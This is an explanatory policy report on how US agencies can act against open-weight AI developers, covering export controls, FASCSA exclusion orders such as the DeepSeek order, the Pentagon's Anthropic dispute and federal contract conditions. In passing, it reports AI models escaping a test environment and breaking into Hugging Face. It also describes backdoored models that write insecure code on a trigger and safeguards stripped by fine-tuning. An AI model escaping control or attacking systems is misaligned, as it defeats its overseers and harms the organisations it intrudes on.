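# How the US government can act against open-weight AI developers without new legislation

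## Open-weight models and the powers agencies already hold

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Most of the capable ones now come from China; *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Congress has passed no law on publishing such models, but federal agencies can still act against the companies behind them. Older statutes give agencies power over government purchasing, foreign trade and deceptive business practices, and officials can also criticise a company publicly or make requests of it privately. Those statutes were written with suppliers, exporters and advertisers in mind. How well the agencies' powers work on a file that anyone can copy depends on what the file is and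 who holds it.

### What publication gives away

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) likens them to dials. Anyone who has the weights can keep adjusting them, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a company's own data. To run the model, a user needs only the file, the software and enough computing power, which a personal device can supply for the smallest models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model yet when its weights went online on 27 July 2026. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that developers anywhere, including in the United States, could from then on use, copy, modify and distribute it.

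A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can still switch the model off. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No such letter could have taken Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 out of use on 28 July, because even if Moonshot had deleted its own copy, every other copy would have kept running. Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It also does not learn who runs the model or for what, because a model on someone else's hardware does not have to send anything back to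 its developer.

Many users want to run models independently of the developer. In July 2026 some OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety guardrails hindered the work. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (the international name of the Chinese developer Zhipu), on its own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, uses the incident to argue against banning foreign weights. The same independence helps attackers, who can remove a model's safeguards through further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that doing this to Zhipu's newest model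 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, concluded in a 2024 report that restrictions on open-weight models work best before release, because removing a capability from circulation afterward may be impossible.

Open source requires more than open weights, though officials and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with the code used to train and run it, detailed information about the training data, and the freedom to use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Most open-weight releases leave out the data, so an agency can test how such a model behaves but cannot reconstruct what went into it. Some releases carry restrictive licences. The House Homeland Security Committee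 reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer can sue a user who breaks the licence terms, but the licence gives it no technical means of stopping them.

Copying also produces derivative models, which people make from an existing model by fine-tuning it, merging it with another, compressing it or training on its outputs. Training on outputs, called distillation, requires many answers from the model but no access to its weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in bulk, in violation of its terms of service. Unlike a publisher of open weights, which has no accounts to ban, the owner of a closed model can respond by restricting access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou,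 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

Derivatives make it harder for an agency to identify which models a restriction covers. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would restrict models "substantially derived" from named Chinese systems, whether by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Someone would still have to prove that a model was derived from one of those systems, which may not be apparent if the file has been renamed.

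### From developer to host to business user

An open-weight model usually passes through three kinds of company before it reaches the public. The developer trains and publishes the model. A host stores the files for download, or runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A business user builds the model into a product. The business user may have little connection to the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The delivery company DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese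 model families, said the same.

Without a payment or contract between the two companies, an agency has no transaction to block. It has to choose which company to pressure, and that choice is very different when the developer is American than when it is a Chinese company with no US office or contracts.

Agencies can subpoena an American developer, take testimony from its employees and hold it to the promises it has made to customers. The developer often has or wants federal contracts too. Agencies can therefore use every power they have in this field against it, but an order that binds the company after it publishes a model's weights doesn't affect the copies other people hold.

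US agencies have far less leverage over the Chinese developer. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices, can extend to foreign conduct that foreseeably injures people in the United States, but an FTC order is hard to enforce against a company with no American assets. A ban on federal purchases doesn't reduce the developer's revenue if it never sold to the government. The US government can try to deny it inputs, especially advanced chips and rented computing power, and can restrict Americans' dealings with it. Direct authority over such a developer lies with China's government, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that government still undecided about how to balance open release against control.

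Pressure over Chinese models therefore tends to fall on American hosts and business users. In 2024, NTIA raised the possibility of requiring hosts to keep restricted weights off their sites, but it did not examine in detail which statute would allow this. A takedown would make a model harder to find, but it would not remove copies that users already have or those on servers abroad.

Many businesses use open-weight models, but they are hard to count because free downloads don't appear in spending figures. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, provides a partial measure. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures exclude models that companies run on their own servers, as Airbnb does.

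### What each power can compel

The levers differ in their legal footing, and the footing decides what a company must do when an official invokes one.

| Legal footing | Examples | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Formal order under an existing statute | Exclusion and removal order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA); FTC order under Section 5; Entity List designation under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Those whom the order binds must stop, remove or seek a licence for something specific |
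| Condition the government sets as a buyer | Contract clause under the federal procurement statutes | A contractor must keep the terms it accepted; a company that refuses them loses the sale |
| Demand for information | Section 6(b) order for a study, or civil investigative demand in a law-enforcement case, both under the FTC Act | The recipient must hand over documents or answers; it need not change its product |
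| Speech or request | Public warning, published test result, private call, voluntary review before release | Nothing |

An order may bind a different party from the one it targets. When the Department of Homeland Security used FASCSA against DeepSeek in 2026, the order required federal civilian agencies to act. It did not affect private use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). Similarly, an Entity List designation names a foreign company, but those who export to it must apply for the licences.

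Officials also use these powers together. The FTC can demand documents and use them as evidence for a later Section 5 order. Companies are more likely to comply with a request that has no legal force when the official making it could also open an investigation or withhold a contract. This informal pressure, which lawyers also call jawboning, is an attempt to change private conduct by request, criticism or threat, without a formal order. It is quick and needs no evidentiary record, which also makes it difficult to challenge.

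### Washington's changing view of open weights

Officials' willingness to use these powers depends on the administration's view of open models, which has changed more than once. In a 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting model weights but left open the possibility of doing so later. It recommended that the government monitor open models by collecting evidence, comparing it with set thresholds and acting when a model crossed them. It also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this.

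It recommended tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that gap at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. That leaves very little time for an agency that has to gather evidence and consult other departments before it can issue an order.

The Trump administration began by encouraging open models. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models and said the government should create a supportive environment for open releases, partly because American open models could become a standard abroad. The following month Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the debate over a ban as belonging to the previous administration's time. Export Compliance Daily's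 *White House Official: US Should Export, Not Ban, Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) interpreted the remark as opposition to export controls on open weights.

Attitudes changed after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and independent rankings put it among the best models in the world. Within about a week, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He said legitimate distillation was fair but called covert distillation theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible.

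Chinese developers may depend less on distillation than the theft charge implies. Uren cites Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could account for K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks its role is overstated. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, so it would have had reason to say the opposite. If they are right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers somewhat, but they could still publish strong models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had his own grievance over distillation but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation, and Chinese open-weight models remained legal in the American commercial market.

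### Why export controls fit published weights poorly

Export controls don't cover most published weights, though they are the tool officials have threatened most loudly to use. Under *§ 734.7 Published* of the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting on a public website counts. The only exceptions are for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make firearms.

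In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, presumably because requiring a licence does little when a better model is free to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

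Commerce could try to add an exception to § 734.7 for weights, since the section is a regulation and the department has already added one for firearm files. The new exception would face a constitutional objection. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that § 734.7 parallels an exception for informational materials in sanctions law, and that both reflect First Amendment values of free access to information.

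Even a valid exception would do little about Chinese models. Export rules cover items that leave the United States and items with enough American technology in them that move between other countries, but an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also control an item made and located abroad if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology, and an agency might argue that weights trained on American chips qualify. Even if that argument succeeded, nobody could recover the copies already in circulation.

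The Entity List does not close the gap either, because it restricts what goes to a listed developer rather than the use of its models. SiliconANGLE therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it describes it as an effective ban on American companies using the developer's models without a licence. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Zhipu kept publishing models. Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 eighteen months after the listing, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal testers rated Zhipu's newest release the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

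Export controls are more useful before a developer publishes its weights. An American developer that still holds its weights privately could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. That letter itself stretched the rules by treating access to a hosted model as a controlled release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had consistently held that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

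The practical way to act against a Chinese developer is to restrict its access to computing power. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule may slow the training of the next Kimi model, but it does not affect the weights that American companies have already downloaded.

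## Excluding a developer from federal purchasing

As a customer, the government has some control over copies of a model already in circulation. It can refuse to buy any product that contains the model, and it can make its agencies delete their copies. The main statute for this is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which Congress passed in 2018 after a dispute over Russian antivirus software. The first published order under it, in 2025, named a Swiss software company, and the order against DeepSeek followed in July 2026.

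### From Kaspersky to a standing procedure

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find and remove the products of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company whose antivirus software could read nearly every file on a machine. The department used a binding operational directive, which the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets it issue to protect civilian networks. Agencies had 90 days to begin the removal. The directive applied to the agencies rather than their suppliers, and it expressly exempted Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products.

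Congress went further that December, when section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 barred every federal department from using anything Kaspersky had developed or provided, in whole or in part. Kaspersky sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban the following year.

FASCSA replaced the slow process of passing a statute for each suspect company with a procedure officials can start themselves. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the act to the Kaspersky directive. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from seven parts of the government, including the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies.

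A case can start with a referral from inside or outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). An American AI company could therefore refer a Chinese competitor. The council then reviews public and non-public information about the supplier. Its rules require it to consider, among other things, the product's access to data, a foreign government's influence over the supplier, and whether milder measures could reduce the risk.

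If the council finds the risk too high, it recommends barring new purchases (exclusion), removing what agencies already have (removal), or both. The statute does not guarantee the supplier notice until this point. The notice gives the grounds for the recommendation, except anything the government withholds for national security, and the supplier has 30 days to argue against them. The notice stays confidential unless an order follows.

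The council cannot issue the order itself, so it sends its recommendation to three officials, who each decide for a different part of the government: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier excluded from one part can still sell to the other two. If all three officials issue orders, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's shared purchasing contracts, also helps remove the supplier from those contracts.

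A supplier has 60 days to challenge the order in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The court can strike down an order that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, exceeds the government's authority under the statute, or lacks substantial support in the record. The government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

### What contractors have to do

An order binds agencies, and contract clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) extends it to the companies that sell to them. The clause forbids contractors from supplying a prohibited product or using one to perform the contract. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* notes that contractors must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for new orders, which the clause requires at least once every three months.

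Before bidding, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would be supplying or using anything prohibited. The regulation defines this as a search for information the company already possesses and doesn't require an audit. A contractor that later discovers a prohibited product has three business days to report it and another ten to describe what it has done in response. It must include the same duties in its subcontracts. A contractor can also disclose the problem and ask the agency to seek a waiver.

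The regulation is less clear about what counts as use. The National Law Review wrote in its advice on the Acronis order that contractors could only speculate about what "use" the clause prohibits. For instance, backup software on a company's payroll server supports every contract the company has without being part of any of them. Use is even harder to define for language models, because a programmer can ask one to check a few lines of code and leave no trace of it in the product.

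An overhaul of the FAR has since moved the requirements to FAR 40.204-1, according to a notice from OPM, the government's personnel office. Newer contracts may therefore list these duties under a different number.

Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, was the first company publicly excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The Director of National Intelligence barred it from intelligence agencies' purchasing and ordered its products removed from their systems and from other systems that hold the most sensitive classified information. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order has no end date and took effect on 11 July 2025, but did not appear on SAM.gov, the database where contractors check for such orders, until 18 September.

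The public entry for the order, reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, gives no account of what Acronis did beyond a reference to information the government had given the company in its notice. The order also affects sales outside the intelligence agencies. According to Inside Government Contracts, it bars contractors from supplying Acronis products to any agency that has chosen to adopt the order, and the National Law Review reported that GSA had already sent contractors notices that the order applied to them.

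### The order against DeepSeek

Agencies began restricting DeepSeek long before anyone used FASCSA against it. In January 2025, when the company's chatbot became popular in the United States, the Navy told its personnel by email not to use DeepSeek's AI "in any capacity", for work or privately (Tech.co, *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*). The Commerce Department also blocked DeepSeek, and New York, Texas and Virginia restricted it in state government. One state order covered state devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025).

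These were mostly bans on an app, which an agency can enforce by blocking the download and the web address. Congress took the same approach in section 6604 of the defence act for 2026, which requires intelligence agencies to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their national security systems. The text, available in AGORA's *Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems*, allows exceptions for national security and research. It does not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether the section covers a copy of a DeepSeek model under another name on an agency's own server.

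Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued on the council's recommendation, goes further. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order in detail, drawing on the Federal Register notice of 20 October 2026 (document 2026-21447).

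Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's online service. The company keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the state broad access to private companies' infrastructure. Users give personal details to open an account, and the service may track their devices. Prompts from government staff or vendors could send sensitive data to China and provide intelligence on Americans or federal programmes. The order also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one stated risk applies to a downloaded copy, which is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

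The order does not rely on the accusation that DeepSeek distilled American models, although officials had been making it for months. FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a product, extract data through it or otherwise interfere with how it works. Copying a competitor's model may be unfair, but it doesn't in itself make the copy more dangerous to the agency that runs it.

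Johnson (2026) points out in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that some of the privacy concerns would apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. The order nevertheless names only DeepSeek. An agency could replace a DeepSeek model with Alibaba's Qwen without breaching the order, although Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese laws. To exclude Alibaba as well, the council would have to make a case against it.

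The order leaves other gaps because it exempts civilian agencies' national security systems and the compartmented systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Section 6604 covers a national security system only if an intelligence agency or someone acting for it runs the system. Neither the order nor Section 6604 therefore covers a classified system at a civilian agency with no intelligence role.

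The order's cover gives 24 July as its original release date, though Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The department filed the notice with the Federal Register on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), and the notice appeared the next day. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also treats it as a July order that became public in October.

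Those 88 days matter because agencies had to ask for exceptions "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared. Bot Mutiny observes that the notice doesn't specify how to count them. Agencies presumably received the order in July and could have applied in time. But unless the department counts from publication, a contractor that first read the order in the Federal Register was too late to ask its agency customer to apply.

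An agency that applies needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and must propose any other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, makes the decision. Until removal is complete, the order only encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, keep fuller logs and flag unusual activity.

### A help-desk tool trained on DeepSeek's answers

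The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" covers much more than the Kaspersky directive did, and how much it covers depends on how an official interprets it. Udinmwen reports that tracking third-party products will be a major challenge.

Suppose a contractor sells the Department of Agriculture a help-desk tool built on an American open-weight model. A small company in Ohio generated 50,000 support answers with a DeepSeek model, fine-tuned the American model on them, and published the result. The contractor downloaded the fine-tuned model and runs it on servers in Virginia. The tool contains no DeepSeek parameters, and DeepSeek has no contract with anyone involved.

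DeepSeek made neither the tool nor the model inside it, so the order can cover the tool only as a third-party product. On a narrow reading, a "DeepSeek implementation" is a working copy of a DeepSeek model, and a product is "developed using" one only if it contains that copy or calls it over the internet. The help-desk tool would then be lawful. On a broad reading, the order covers any product for which someone ran a DeepSeek model at some stage of development. The Ohio company did so, and the Department of Agriculture would have to remove the tool.

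The narrow reading is more workable. If any use during development counted, the order would cover a spreadsheet program if one of its programmers had once asked DeepSeek to fix a bug. It might also cover many recent language models, since DeepSeek's answers now appear across the web pages that developers use for training. But a contractor can't be sure that an agency will read the order narrowly. A company that knowingly makes a false statement about its products to win federal business risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, and many companies would rather replace the model than argue about what "implementation" means.

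As Bot Mutiny describes the two instructions, the one on removal covers third-party products, but the one on purchasing does not mention them. A sensible contracting officer would not buy a tool that the agency must delete immediately, but a contractor accused of breaching its purchasing clause could argue that the order never prohibited the sale.

The answer also depends on who did the fine-tuning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models that it had trained on answers from its R1 model. Those are DeepSeek products, so the order covers them whatever "implementations" means. If the Ohio company had trained the same Llama model on the same answers, coverage would depend on the third-party wording, even though the two models might behave almost identically.

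The contractor may also be unable to find out where a model came from. Its reasonable inquiry extends to information it already has, which here is a downloaded file and whatever description the Ohio company published with it. The contractor will know of DeepSeek's involvement if the description mentions it, but if the description lists only "synthetic support conversations", the contractor would have to ask the Ohio company, which has no contract with it and no duty to reply.

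Technical tests can help identify some derivatives. When someone fine-tunes a DeepSeek model, the new parameters usually stay close to the old ones, and an examiner who has both files can measure the similarity. An American model trained on DeepSeek's answers shows no such similarity, because its parameters come from the original American model. An examiner could check whether the model uses phrasing typical of DeepSeek or identifies itself as DeepSeek, but a model can learn either from the open web. The traffic monitoring that the order encourages would find nothing, because the tool never contacts China.

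That last fact also undermines the main reason for the order. When an Agriculture employee types a question into the help-desk tool, the text goes to a server in Virginia. DeepSeek doesn't receive it, so China's government can't obtain it from DeepSeek. The worries about accounts, device tracking and the iPhone app don't apply either. The same would be true if the contractor ran an unmodified DeepSeek model on the same servers.

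The risk of malware or hidden flaws remains, and it is more serious for the unmodified model than for the help-desk tool. Some older file formats for weights can run code when opened, although newer formats prevent this. A developer could also train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, such as writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain agency, and ordinary testing might miss it. A model that can browse the web or send email could send data out, though network controls can block this. The Ohio company received only text from DeepSeek. It could read and filter that text before training on it, though it might miss a subtle error or a politically slanted answer.

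The case for removing the help-desk tool is therefore weak, but the contractor would have trouble arguing this in court, because FASCSA gives the right to petition to a party that the government has notified of the order, which would normally be DeepSeek. An exception is also unlikely, because few help desks are critical to an agency's mission. The contractor's cheapest option is probably to fine-tune the American model again on another model's answers. This would take the contractor some time and money, and DeepSeek would bear none of the expense.

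### Using exclusion against an American company

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested exclusion against a domestic developer. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, unlike DeepSeek, depended on federal customers. It had refused the Pentagon's demand to allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models. On 27 February, about an hour before a deadline set by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, President Trump directed all agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Orders Government To Stop Using Anthropic's AI*.

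Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He barred military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with the company and gave it six months to hand its work to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, a site where agencies can use AI models, and from its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that the whole government can use. GigaLaw's *Trump Orders U.S. Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic's Products* notes that officials had previously used the supply-chain-risk process only against foreign companies.

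The executive branch did all this by announcement. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* was still advising contractors to list their uses of Claude and prepare to stop "should a formal exclusion order be issued". A cautious contractor would start looking for another supplier at that point, whether or not the announcement had legal force.

The Pentagon supplied a legal basis in early March, when it formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. Neither route goes through the Federal Acquisition Security Council. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. It defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to a San Francisco company. 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of FASCSA, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own technology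 purchases. Its definition covers sabotage by "any person", so it fits a domestic company more easily.

Both statutes require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency head can act first when there is an urgent national security need. Both powers concern what the government buys and what contractors supply to it, so neither lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor to use Claude in purely commercial work, as Hegseth's announcement appeared to do.

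Anthropic had to sue in two courts because FASCSA requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while the rest of the case belonged in a district court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She found that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation during the litigation. The court accepted that Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during an armed conflict.

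Those rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts in April but able to work with civilian agencies. The government appealed Judge Lin's injunction, and the D.C. Circuit scheduled argument for May in the case before it. Neither ruling finally decided whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. A designation can be expensive for a company with large federal sales even if the company eventually defeats it, because customers leave long before the litigation ends.

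An American open-weight developer would be exposed in some of the same ways. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. If the Pentagon designated Reflection, for example, the company would lose military contracts and perhaps some investors. But a ban on commercial activity with Reflection would not cover a contractor that had downloaded Beam for free. A formal FASCSA order could, because it can prohibit a product based on who made it, even if nobody paid for it.

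Agencies would also depend less on Reflection than the Pentagon did on Anthropic. Anthropic could have withdrawn Claude, and the six-month handover existed because the military needed a replacement. An agency running Beam on its own servers can keep using it without Reflection's cooperation, which gives Reflection less to bargain with in a dispute over terms. Because the agency holds its own copy, exclusion takes effect only when officials delete the model from their systems.

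### Bills that would widen exclusion

FASCSA works one supplier at a time, which is slow when a dozen Chinese companies publish strong models. Members of Congress have proposed covering these companies together, but none of the three main proposals had become law by mid-October 2026.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 has the broadest treatment of derivative models. Zhou reports that it would require the Pentagon to prohibit the purchase, deployment or use of models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Huawei. The bill counts distilled models as derivatives, which would resolve much of the argument over the help-desk tool if the Army were the customer. Officials would still have to decide whether 50,000 training answers make an American model "substantially derived" from DeepSeek's.

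The No Adversarial AI Act would apply to federal agencies generally. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would keep a list of AI from foreign adversaries, and agencies could use the listed AI only under limited exceptions. The bill's sponsor is John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He welcomed the DeepSeek order in the committee's statement of 19 October, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), and described his bill as a further step that Congress had yet to pass.

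Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, on 1 October. It would bar agencies from buying or using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" and give the White House budget office 60 days to write the rules. Agencies would have to remove covered applications and could not buy software that relies on a restricted model, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. An American company that builds its product on Qwen would lose its federal customers. Agencies might still be able to buy the help-desk tool, because it no longer relies on DeepSeek after training.

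The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again. The defence bill has the best prospects, since Congress passes one nearly every year, but House and Senate negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber wants. Zhou expects that firms serving federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries may cut back on Chinese models without waiting for the outcome. A software company that sells the same product to the Army and to supermarkets would usually rather maintain one version than two, so a rule about federal purchasing can change what its private customers receive.

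## Conditions written into federal contracts

A contract condition applies to any model a vendor offers, and the vendor accepts the condition to get the sale. Officials don't have to name a supplier and make a case against it, as they must to exclude one. Presidents set these conditions mainly under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them make policy for economical and efficient federal purchasing.

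### From executive order to subcontract

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy a large language model (an AI model that generates text) only if the model follows two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires the model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

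An executive order binds agencies, so officials still had to turn this one into terms that vendors would sign. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the White House, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires compliance terms in every new LLM contract and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls OMB's earlier AI memos "intermediate instruments" because they convert broad principles into procedures that officials can follow.

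The Department of Energy then wrote a clause for its own contracts. According to Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the clause treats compliance as "material" to a vendor's eligibility for award and payment. It also extends to subcontractors at every tier, so a small software company that has never dealt with the department can take on a duty from the president's order through its contract with a larger firm.

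The word "material" in the clause helps the agency end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it exposes the vendor to liability under the False Claims Act if it knowingly misstates its compliance. Contractors have reason to protect themselves by demanding the same promises from their own suppliers, and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises them to do so.

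Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act as an example of purchasing terms that spread to the private market. The section requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products qualified, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents.

Congress wrote Section 508, but the executive branch can start the same process alone. FedRAMP, the security approval for cloud services, began as OMB guidance and became a practical requirement for selling those services to agencies before Congress put it into statute. An agency can also start without a contract clause, by scoring bidders higher if they do what it prefers. Tillipman expects such preferences to become minimum requirements.

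### What vendors must disclose

OMB requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them an LLM. The vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles, and at least one "card", a document in which the developer summarises a model's training, risks and test results.

For more sensitive uses, such as a public chatbot, an agency can also request the standing instructions that steer the model's answers, bias test results, and details of any training outside the United States. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the vendor changed. It can also ask whether anyone modified the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules.

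That last question is awkward for a company reselling a Chinese model. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer that trains a model to comply may publish weights that reflect that training. The reseller probably can't find out exactly what the developer did. OMB acknowledges that what a third-party vendor can disclose depends on whether the developer will cooperate. An agency might still decide that such a model isn't neutral, but OMB's guidance does not bar any particular model.

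One advantage of open-weight models in federal contracting is that an agency can test the exact file it will use, as often as it likes. With a closed model, the agency relies heavily on the vendor's own test results, because OMB tells agencies to avoid making vendors hand over weights.

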